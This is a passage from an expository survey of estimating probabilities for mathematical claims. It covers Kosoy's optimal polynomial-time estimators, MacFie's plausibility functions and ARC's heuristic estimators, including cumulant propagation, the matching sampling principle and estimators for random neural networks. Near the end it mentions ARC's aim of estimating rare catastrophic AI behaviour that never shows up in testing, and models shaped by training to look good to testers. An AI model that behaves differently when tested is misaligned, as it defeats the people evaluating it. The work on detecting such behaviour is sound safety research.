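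These constraints rule out more than labeling every answer "true". Suppose a question has three candidate answers, one of them right. Swapping "true" and "false" in the correct labels would make two different answers true, which the rule forbids. But the rule still allows all three to be labeled "false". Ruling that out requires another fact, such as that the right answer is among the candidates.

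When two answers disagree, a consistency check does not determine which should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) compares a model's description of its own behaviour with what it actually does. The researchers ask the model for a rule, such as when it would refuse a request, and give it requests of that kind. A scoring function gives a high score if the rule correctly predicts the response. In one example, the original model complies with a request even though its rule does not predict that it will. Training can fix the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule, and either change earns a high score. A developer who cares which one changes would have to hold the rule fixed and train only the behaviour, or the reverse.

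## The best estimate a fast program can make

Answers that agree with one another can still all be wrong. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, suggests a standard based on accuracy. A fast program's estimates are good by this standard if no other fast program would come noticeably closer to the right answers, on average, over a large family of questions.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces the idea with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't test it for primality in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. This raises your estimate of the probability that it is prime from 1/ln 7614829, about 6%, to about 24% (22% with Kosoy's rounding). The bet is worth taking if that probability is above 1/11, so you accept. The number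 turns out to be 271 × 28,099 and you lose, but your estimate was still reasonable. It would have been poor if an equally quick method did better on number plates in general.

### The definition

Take a family of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution for drawing a question. Write f(x) = 1 if the answer to question x is yes and f(x) = 0 if it is no. A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of k, such as k³. A program P that gives each question a number is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

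E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and the error term ε(k) may depend on the rival. In the strictest version, ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. An error term is needed because a rival could always store the answers to a few questions. Kosoy also considers looser error terms, which some of the results below require.

Under squared error, a program scores best by giving the right frequency. Suppose fast programs cannot distinguish between the questions in some group, and the answer to 30% of them is yes. If a program gives every question in the group the probability p, its expected squared error is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². This is smallest at p = 0.3, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5.

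### An easy group and a hard group

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but much of cryptography relies on candidates. One standard candidate raises a fixed number to the power x and takes the remainder after dividing by a huge prime. Let h be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output.

A program must guess whether the number of positions where two random k-bit strings, x and y, both have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 1101 there are two such positions, so the answer is no. A coin toss decides what the program sees. On heads, it sees x and y, which makes the question easy. On tails, it sees only h(x) and y. The answer is still determined, because only one x gives that output, but a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin implies that no fast program can guess it correctly noticeably more than half the time.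 Kosoy uses this theorem to prove that a constant estimate of 1/2 is optimal for such hard questions.

| Estimate | Squared error, easy group | Squared error, hard group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right answer on easy questions, a guess of 0 or 1 on hard ones | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right answer on easy questions, 1/2 on hard ones | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

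The estimator in the last row is optimal. It makes no errors on the easy group, so a noticeably better estimator would have to beat 1/2 on the hard group, which the theorem rules out.

Any two optimal estimators must give nearly the same numbers, except in rare cases. If they differed noticeably on average, a program that ran both and took the midpoint would have a noticeably lower error than at least one of them. Kosoy proves a general uniqueness theorem of this kind.

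### Errors that no fast program can predict

There is a nearly equivalent condition that is often easier to use. For every fast program S whose outputs stay within fixed limits,

|E[(P − f) × S]| ≤ ε(k).

S sees the question and the estimate, and tries to output a positive number where P is too high and a negative one where P is too low. If it succeeds, we can improve P by subtracting a small multiple t of S:

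E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2t E[(P − f)S] + t² E[S²].

Suppose S stays between −1 and 1, and the average of (P − f)S is c. Replacing P with P − cS then reduces the average squared error by at least c². So if no rival can beat P by more than 0.0001, c can be at most 0.01. The error term therefore grows to its square root when we derive unpredictable errors from optimality. Kosoy proves that deriving optimality from unpredictable errors causes no comparable increase. Later work on heuristic estimators uses a related condition.

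The condition shows how a known fact enters an estimate. Suppose a program gives every whole number near one million a 7.2% chance of being prime. This is right on average, but none of the even numbers are prime, and about 14.5% of the odd ones are. Let S be 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The average of (P − f)S is then 0.072, and subtracting 0.072 × S changes the estimates to 0 for even numbers and about 14.5% for odd ones. The squared error falls from 0.067 to 0.062. An optimal estimator must reflect any fact that a fast program could use in this way, even if the person who wrote the estimator didn't know the fact.

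With polynomial time, however, an optimal estimator would test each number for primality, because a polynomial-time test has existed since 2002. To keep it uncertain whether a number is prime, we would have to restrict the programs further. Kosoy suggests using NC, the class of problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly, but does not develop this version.

Implications between claims also restrict optimal estimates. Suppose each x comes with two claims, A(x) and B(x), and A(x) always implies B(x). Take estimators for both whose errors no fast program can predict. A fast program can run both estimators and pick out the cases where the estimate for A(x) is higher than the estimate for B(x). In those cases, A(x) cannot be true more often than B(x). If the estimates for A(x) were noticeably higher on average there, the program could predict the errors of at least one estimator.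 So the estimates can violate P(A(x)) ≤ P(B(x)) only by a negligible amount on average.

This argument requires the implication to be true, but not proved. Optimal estimators therefore have some of the logical omniscience that limited reasoners lack, though only about relations that hold throughout a family of questions. A mathematician without an optimal estimator still benefits from finding a proof, because it can reveal where her estimates are wrong.

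### Combining and conditioning estimates

Kosoy shows that estimators with unpredictable errors follow several familiar laws of probability, up to small error terms:

- If two claims are never both true, the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate that one of them is true.
- Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of A for questions drawn only from those where B is true. B must not be too rare.
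- If knowing whether B is true gives a fast program no useful information about A, then under suitable conditions the product of their estimates is optimal for "A and B". Number theorists often presume independence, but here someone has to establish it.

Optimal estimators are also well calibrated, under some technical assumptions. Among the questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the share whose answer is yes lies in that range, give or take √(ε/α), where α is the share of all questions that received such estimates. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 2 percentage points when α is 25% and 10 points when α is 1%.

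Conditional estimates can make sense even when the condition is false. An estimator scored only on questions where B is true can normally output anything on the other questions. But if no fast program can distinguish the questions where B is false, the estimator cannot treat them differently, and Kosoy proves that its outputs on them are also nearly unique. This gives a definite meaning to some "what if" questions about false mathematical statements.

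### When optimal estimators exist

Proving that a particular estimator is optimal requires proving that no fast program can beat it, which is usually very difficult. Kosoy's general existence theorems use a looser error term and give the estimator a time budget t as well as a question size k. For each k, the sum of the error terms over all budgets, weighted by 1/(t log t), must be at most a constant times log log of some polynomial in k. Since the weights alone add up to infinity, the errors must be small for most budgets, measured on a very slowly growing scale, but they can be large for some.

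One theorem covers every family of questions, however hard, but the estimator needs *advice*, a string that depends on the size and the budget but not on the question. For each size and budget, the advice is the best short program, and its length grows only logarithmically. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that program, and sometimes no algorithm can find it. When such an algorithm exists, Kosoy suggests thinking of advice as slow preparation that makes fast answers possible later.

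The other theorem applies if a fast program can produce random questions together with answers that are right on average. This is possible even for the hard group above, because one can choose x and y, work out the answer, and only then compute h(x). The estimator does the following, where L is the base-2 logarithm of its time budget, rounded down:

1. It generates L⁴ questions with answers.
2. It runs every program of at most L bits on all of them, within the time budget.
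3. It picks the program with the smallest total squared error and runs it on the new question.

This estimator uses random bits but needs no advice beyond what the question generator uses. It is optimal even compared with estimators that receive logarithmic advice, but it is far from practical. With a limit of a million steps per run, L is 19, so it would run about a million programs on 130,321 questions, taking up to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ steps. Those programs would also be at most 19 bits long, which is shorter than three characters of ordinary text.

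Without advice, some families have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question of each size. A program that always outputs 0 is perfect at every size where the answer is no, and one that always outputs 1 is perfect at every other size. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both, so it must be nearly right at every size. If no fast program can do that, no optimal estimator exists.

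This rules out 0.301, the sensible answer to the Benford test. The tower sequence has only one claim for each n, so at every n either a constant 0 or a constant 1 beats a constant 0.301. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by judging estimates over the whole sequence. Drawing n at random from 1 to k would also allow averaging over many claims, but someone has to choose that distribution.

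### Fair bets and the choice of questions

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, starts from betting and reaches a similar standard. A person's *plausibility* for an unproved statement is a number representing the odds she would accept on it. A *plausibility function* assigns such a number to every question in a family, and a scoring rule such as squared error compares the numbers with the truth. MacFie limits the amount of computation and looks for the best function a program can compute within that limit. Raising the limit changes the best plausibilities, much as new information changes probabilities in ordinary probability theory.

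MacFie averages a function's score over a distribution that reflects the questions people meet in practice. Scoring the function by its worst question would make the problem trivial, because always answering 1/2 would be best unless the program could solve every question exactly.

In a version with a market, a seller offers a ticket for each question x at price p(x), and the ticket pays f(x). A buyer who takes g(x) tickets, with negative numbers for sales, gains

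Σ (f(x) − p(x)) g(x).

This expression matches the one in the condition on unpredictable errors, except that it has the opposite sign and is a sum instead of an average. So that condition means no fast trader can make a noticeable average profit. The difference between a sum and an average can matter a great deal. MacFie cites a result about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Unless this problem has a fast solution, some fast trader can gain more than a fixed amount infinitely often, whatever fast program sets the prices. The trader could do this by finding a few mispriced formulas, which might hardly affect an average over randomly drawn formulas.

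The choice of distribution remains partly subjective. MacFie points out that people can place the same question in different families, and that a family may not have a unique best function. In the coin example, the estimate for a hard question is 1/2, but if we draw only hard questions whose answer is yes, the best estimate for the same question is 1.

Kosoy has a partial answer to this worry. An optimal estimator remains optimal under a new distribution if a fast program can calculate how much more or less weight that distribution gives each question, and if the theory allows enough advice. For example, making the coin land heads 90% of the time would not change any of the estimates. But if the new distribution covers only a thousandth of the old one, the error term becomes a thousand times larger. For a single question out of 2ᵏ, the error term will usually be too large for the guarantee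 to be useful.

### A single famous conjecture

*What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* points out that the best program for a single conjecture just prints the right answer. Dividing the conjecture into stages does not help. For Goldbach's conjecture, we could ask for each k whether there is a counterexample below 10ᵏ. If the conjecture is true, a program that always prints 0 is always right. If it is false, a program that always prints 1 is right from some k onwards. An optimal estimate must approach the truth in either case, so we cannot use this standard to justify staying 90% confident in the conjecture.

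One defence is that the theory was never meant for such claims. Kosoy contrasts "7614829 is prime", which a known amount of calculation can settle, with "there are no odd perfect numbers" (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), which might never be settled. It is much less clear that a probability for the second claim means anything. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a mathematician decide whether to spend years on Goldbach's conjecture.

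MacFie suggests judging general methods of estimation instead of individual numbers, since people tend to use the same heuristics across many problems. The random model of the primes, for instance, has a long record of accurate predictions. This defence seems better because it explains why the model deserves some trust on Goldbach's conjecture too. But someone still has to judge whether the conjecture resembles the questions in that record, and squared error doesn't measure that resemblance.

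The same problem affects a forecast by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. Readers could agree on that figure only if they agreed on the family of questions behind it. They would also need to be careful about building on such results, because if 100,000 independent claims each had a probability of 0.99999, the chance that all were true would be only about 37%.

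Kurt Gödel considered a similar claim, that for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. He said that its probability approaches 1 as one checks larger n. The logician George Boolos asked at which n the probability would pass 0.999. MacFie treats the checked digits as an extra resource for the program. But the claim is still a single sentence, and if it is decidable, a program can store its truth value. Boolos's question has no answer until someone chooses a family of similar claims and a way of sampling from it.

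## Estimators that take heuristic arguments as input

One reason to trust the random model of the primes is its record of accurate predictions. A mathematician can also judge a prediction by reading the argument behind it, without first choosing a family of similar claims. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask what a program would need in order to do the same. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on AI safety.

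A *heuristic estimator* is modeled on a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". The estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments about it, which someone else has to find, and always returns a number. It accepts a set because a single heuristic argument rarely settles a question. If one person finds a reason to raise the estimate and another finds a reason to lower it, the estimator has to use both.

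The equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ shows the kind of reasoning these estimators are meant to capture. To estimate the chance that it has a solution in positive whole numbers, a reasoner first treats "x is a sum of two fourth powers" and "x is a fourth power" as unrelated, and then takes further facts into account.

| Fact added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None (independence only) | 2.8% |
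| No solution has 6 as the larger number on the left | 2.3% |
| A solution with a common factor implies a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common at the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Fermat proved that there is no solution, so two of the four true facts moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

These percentages cover only the chance of a numerical coincidence, not the possibility that someone will notice a new connection. The same method gives probability 1 to the claim that n and n + 1 are both prime infinitely often, until someone notices that one of them is always even. An estimate of 100% can therefore be revised, unlike a probability of 1 in Bayesian updating.

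### What a reasonable estimator should do

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. Christiano and colleagues list six desirable properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates are linear, so that G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π) for constants a and b.
3. Estimates respect proofs. Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the program receives.
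4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities. None of the six requires logical omniscience. For example, the estimate of "2" has to be 2, but the estimate of "2 × 2" need not be 4 until the estimator is given an argument that includes the multiplication.

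In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. For example, taking the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds breaks linearity, because the midpoint for a sum need not equal the sum of the midpoints, as with the possible outputs of program p.

They do not require every argument to improve the estimate, because a true fact can make it less accurate, as the correction for divisibility by 2 did for twin primes. Someone who chooses which arguments the estimator receives can usually exploit this to mislead it, much as the manipulator misled Demski's reasoner.

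For well-understood questions, they want estimates to be more stable. One such question is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, produces an output of 256 zeros. If each output behaves like 256 independent coin flips, the expected number of such inputs is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/e, about 63%. An argument that changed this figure substantially would be a major discovery in cryptography. So there should be a formal version of the coin-flip argument that keeps the estimate near 63%, even if someone adds misleading arguments.

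Combining two good arguments can be difficult too. Suppose each road in a network of one-way roads between towns has a number, and the weight of a round trip through every town is the product of the numbers along it. We want to estimate the total weight of all such trips. A first estimate assumes that every road has the average number. One person improves it by averaging the roads out of each town separately, which halves the estimate. Another averages the roads into each town, which cuts the original estimate to 40%. Treating these corrections as independent gives 20% of the original. When a few roads carry most of the weight, however, this combined estimate can be worse than the original. The calculation treats roads as random draws, with probabilities proportional to their numbers. Drawing the same road twice violates both the condition that one road leaves each town and the condition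 that one road enters each town. The conditions are therefore related, and correcting for repeated roads usually improves the estimate.

### Passing means and covariances through a circuit

A circuit is a good test of these ideas because it consists entirely of simple steps. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be fair coin flips that equal 0 or 1. One gate computes a = x₁x₂, which is 1 if both inputs are 1. Another computes b = x₂x₃, and the last computes the output, ab. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses this circuit to show how independence can fail.

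If we treat the inputs of every gate as independent, a and b each have mean 1/4, so the estimate for the output is 1/16. But the output is 1 whenever all three flips are 1, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is too low because a and b both depend on x₂.

*Covariance propagation* corrects this. The covariance of two quantities, Cov(u, v), is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so it is zero for independent quantities. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which is 1/4 for a fair coin flip. The method uses two rules for a gate that multiplies u and v:

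mean of uv = (mean of u)(mean of v) + Cov(u, v)

Cov(uv, w) = (mean of u) Cov(v, w) + (mean of v) Cov(u, w).

The second rule assumes that u, v and w have no three-way relation beyond what their covariances show. For our circuit, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Different coin flips have covariance 0, and Cov(x₂, x₂) = 1/4.
2. Since a = x₁x₂, Cov(a, x₂) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The covariance of a with x₃ is 0.
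3. Since b = x₂x₃, Cov(b, a) = 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.
4. The mean of the output is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is exactly right.

An argument in this system is a list of pairs of gates whose covariances are worth tracking. The program sets all other covariances to zero, so it presumes independence for every pair not on the list. This saves time, because a circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs.

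Covariances cannot capture every relation. Let y equal 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise, so that x₁, x₂ and y can never all be 1. Any two of them are independent, so their covariances are all 0, and an estimate based only on means and covariances gives all three being 1 a probability of 1/8. A third-order *cumulant* measures the part of a three-way relation that means and covariances leave out. Here it is −1/8, and adding it brings the estimate down to 0. *Cumulant propagation* extends the method to groups of three, four or more quantities, and sets every cumulant it does not track to zero.

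Christiano and colleagues consider cumulant propagation inadequate because it does not respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The program has found that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, but has not tracked Cov(X, Z). Then

mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, but a square cannot be negative. Raising the answer to 0 would discard the information behind it, and doing so in the obvious way would break linearity. It is better to estimate the missing covariance, since X and Z are both closely related to Y and so are probably related to each other. Maximum entropy gives Cov(X, Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42.

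The program can also avoid the problem by tracking every covariance, which is slower but still feasible. But the same failure occurs with higher cumulants, and the three researchers knew of no fix for those that avoided an exponential slowdown. Finding one was their main priority in this work in 2022.

### Errors the estimator should not be able to predict

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. The digit for √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all twenty digits are calculated, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

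Before the first calculation, the estimator does not know whether its next estimate will be 85.5, 94.5 or something in between. The average of the ten possibilities is 90, its current estimate. *Iterated estimation* makes this a general rule. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The current estimate is the best guess of what a later, better-informed estimate will be. Bayesian reasoners satisfy a similar law, because anyone who expected new evidence to raise her estimate should already have raised it.

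This rule misses some predictable errors. Suppose an estimator overreacts and moves twice as far as it should after the first calculation. If the digit is 9, it raises the estimate by 9 instead of 4.5, and if the digit is 0, it lowers it by 9. These moves average out to zero, so the estimator still satisfies the rule here. But whenever its new estimate is above 90 it is probably too high, and whenever it is below 90 it is probably too low. *Error orthogonality* excludes this:

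G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π.

It requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with any other estimate made from the same arguments or fewer. For the overreacting estimator, with X = Y, the left side is −2 times the variance of a random digit, or −16.5.

Both rules require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case for expressions that contain G, without improving any other estimate. An estimator is also likely to be a complicated program, so it is hard to work out what it should estimate for its own output.

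The 2024 paper therefore proposes an objective version, called *accuracy*. An estimator is accurate for a chosen predictor X if the true average of (Y − estimate) × X is zero over a known distribution of expressions Y. Accuracy is required only for a list of predictors, whereas Kosoy's optimal estimators meet a similar condition for every fast predictor.

Accuracy can be too hard to compute even for a short list of predictors. For the expected product of several jointly normal quantities, Christiano and colleagues prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, which computer scientists believe takes far longer than finding one. They conjecture that nonlinear estimators have the same problem. Approximate accuracy is achievable under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case remained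 open. No known general estimator satisfies the two appealing rules about self-prediction, and accuracy, their objective substitute, can take too much computation.

### Does every mathematical pattern have an explanation?

Heuristic estimators can be generally reliable only if surprising facts have reasons that someone could give. Suppose twin primes stopped after some point. An estimator given the usual argument for infinitely many twin primes would still predict more of them, unless there were a further argument explaining why they stopped.

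The history of mathematics offers some encouragement. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes alone should leave remainder 3 slightly more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that a significant majority of well-studied patterns now have an adequate heuristic explanation, though many still lack a proof. They regard the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best candidate for an exception.

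This is close to Gowers's no-coincidence principle. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC published a version precise enough to prove or refute, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*. It concerns reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. For such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the question is whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

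For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output with the same ending, so we expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of none at all is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with no such case is therefore an outrageous coincidence unless its structure explains it. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checker exists with these two properties:

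- For every circuit with no such case, some advice string of polynomial length makes the checker accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes the checker accept.

The advice only has to let the checker distinguish the remarkable circuits from nearly all the ordinary ones. It need not be a proof, because the checker may accept some circuits that do have such cases.

The conjecture would be very hard to refute. If every true claim of the form "no input does this" had a short proof, the proof could serve as the advice and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore require showing that some of these claims have no short proof, which would also settle whether P equals NP. Nobody has proved the conjecture either. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson suggested that wide random neural networks could replace random circuits as the standard of ordinary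 behaviour, and studied when such networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs.

The conjecture is only that advice exists. Cryptographers can scramble a circuit so that no fast program is likely to discover why it behaves as it does. Whoever scrambled the circuit could supply the original and the random choices used as advice, so this isn't a counterexample. But it shows that a short explanation can be practically impossible to find.

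### The matching sampling principle

ARC's later work asks how good the resulting estimates should be, and uses random sampling as the benchmark. ARC published its *matching sampling principle* in 2025. Let M be a program with adjustable settings θ, such as a neural network with its weights. It takes a question c and a random input x, and we want its average output over x. The principle conjectures that for each kind of program there is an estimator G with the following property. For any settings θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ, such that for any sample size N:

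1. G takes no longer than running M on about N random inputs, up to a constant factor.
2. Averaged over the questions c, its squared error is at most the average variance of M's output divided by N, which is the error of a sample of size N.
3. G is *mechanistic*.

The question c prevents the explanation from simply stating the average to be estimated. The explanation could do that if there were only one average, but with enough different questions, it is too short to contain all the answers.

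Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so the conjecture is substantive only because it requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose an argument suggests that a program's average output is 0 over all 2ⁿ possible inputs. We then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because the runs reveal only 100 terms of the sum and the estimate for the rest stays at 0. It would give 1 only if it also had an explanation of why the program keeps returning 1.

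ARC believes the principle because a deviation large enough for sampling to detect should have a reason behind it. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple heuristic predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, and a 1% difference across all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is far too large to be chance if the outputs are unrelated. One possible reason is that several gates share an input, as in the small circuit above. The explanation can point this out, and the estimator can then use covariances to correct its estimate.

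Another explanation is that only the first ten bits matter. There are then just 1,024 distinct cases, so 49% could easily arise by chance. Given this explanation, the estimator can ignore the other 90 bits and check the cases one by one. If it has time for only 512, it counts each of the rest as 1/2. If the outputs are effectively coin flips, its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random draws. A mechanistic estimate has only a modest advantage in cases like this, so ARC's general conjecture is about matching sampling rather than beating it.

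The advantage can be much larger for rare events. Suppose a program outputs 1 only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the program outputs 1 with probability 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, but it would take about 10¹⁸ to see all three conditions hold at once. This matters to ARC because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if the system never does so in testing.

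A counterexample to the principle would be a program whose average output differs measurably from every mechanistic estimate, with no short explanation for the difference. Showing that no such explanation exists would be difficult, and without a definition of "mechanistic", people could dispute whether a proposed estimator qualifies. Particular cases are easier to test, because researchers can compare an algorithm's error and running time with those of sampling.

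### Random products and random networks

In one group of test cases, the goal is to estimate the average of a product of random functions. For example, suppose several planes pass through the centre of a sphere and one side of each is chosen. Each plane contributes a factor of 1 on its chosen side and 0 on the other, so the average of the product is the share of the sphere that lies on the chosen side of every plane. In the two-dimensional version, with two lines through the centre of a circle, the share is 1/4 if the directions of the chosen sides are at right angles and 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart.

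ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step, it replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree to keep the calculation manageable, and at the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. In n dimensions, the degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most N. With 100 dimensions and a budget equivalent to N = 10,000 samples, the degree is 2. ARC reports that the method competes with sampling in theory and in practice when the planes are random. ARC also extended the method to random logical formulas and to the *permanent*, a sum of products of matrix entries, for matrices whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

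The most detailed results concern multilayer networks with random weights. Each neuron in such a network adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of a given network when its inputs are independent normal quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest version of their approach works like this:

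1. The total for a first-layer neuron is exactly normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation s that depends on its weights.
2. After ReLU, the mean is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.
3. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs. Its total is only approximately normal, but the algorithm treats it as normal and repeats the calculation.

More accurate versions track cumulants up to some order K. These cumulants describe how neurons vary together and how far the distribution of their totals is from normal. The program receives no separate explanation, because random weights should have no special structure to explain.

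Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, their basic algorithm matches sampling as the number of neurons per layer, n, grows. They also prove that a faster version reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, when ε² is at most about 1/n². Both theorems assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They also describe average performance over random weights, so an individual network can be an exception.

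The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. The researchers ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network to get a nearly exact average for comparison. With 256 neurons per layer, the best algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order four. The squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the layer width n increased, as the theory predicts. When the researchers removed the corrections for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, the error stopped shrinking.

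All these comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. Secondary calculations take up most of the current programs' running time, though the researchers expect better engineering to fix this.

They also tested rare events by asking how often a quantity in the network's last hidden layer exceeds a threshold. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Estimating the probability from that many samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% at a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed all the alternatives they tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

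In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks.

### Networks that have learned something

Training changes the weights to produce particular behaviour, so they no longer look like independent random numbers. The algorithm may then leave out the largest cumulants, and the theorems about random networks give no guarantee for trained networks.

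Wu and colleagues ran one small training experiment, in which they used their estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on random samples. They suggest that their estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network moved away from its random starting point. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Its explanation of such a network consists of tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, but ARC had not found an efficient way to combine them.

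Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had earlier studied rare outputs in small trained language models. One of their methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to the rare output. Another, importance sampling, searched for inputs likely to produce that output and then corrected for the search. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which still learns from examples, did best.

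Wu and colleagues nevertheless repeat ARC's broad conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to how the weights were chosen. They acknowledge that this is bold. It would mean, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about chess and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

Finding the necessary explanations is probably the most serious difficulty. If someone has scrambled a network's weights, there may be no fast program that can recover their structure. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. It conjectures that an "explaining" program can do this in about the same time as the training takes. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher admits that the group does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this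 type we fully understand". He says that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a warning sign.

Even an explanation from someone who watched the training may be impossible to check. Suppose the training program tries millions of random settings and keeps the one whose average output is highest by luck. The explaining program can report this but may have no short proof of it, so the estimator has to rely on the report. ARC accepts this because it judges accuracy over the whole training process. Such an estimator would need more than arguments that anyone can verify.

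Another problem is that nobody has a formula for real inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot. The same ARC researcher would use samples to learn about the inputs and mechanistic reasoning only for the model. For example, if inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output for that distribution. He argues that sampling the inputs is safe because nothing has shaped the natural world to look good to testers, as training may have done to a model. But the approach needs some assumption about the form of the distribution, and ARC has spent little time on the problem.

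David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined the difficulties of ARC's programme, including finding explanations and estimating low probabilities, in a sequence of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In its 2026 account, ARC replies that the sequence appeared before most of the work on matching sampling, and so does not reflect much of what the group now considers central. This reply is fair for random networks, where ARC now has theorems and experiments, but much weaker for finding explanations for trained networks, where ARC itself describes its ideas as half-baked.
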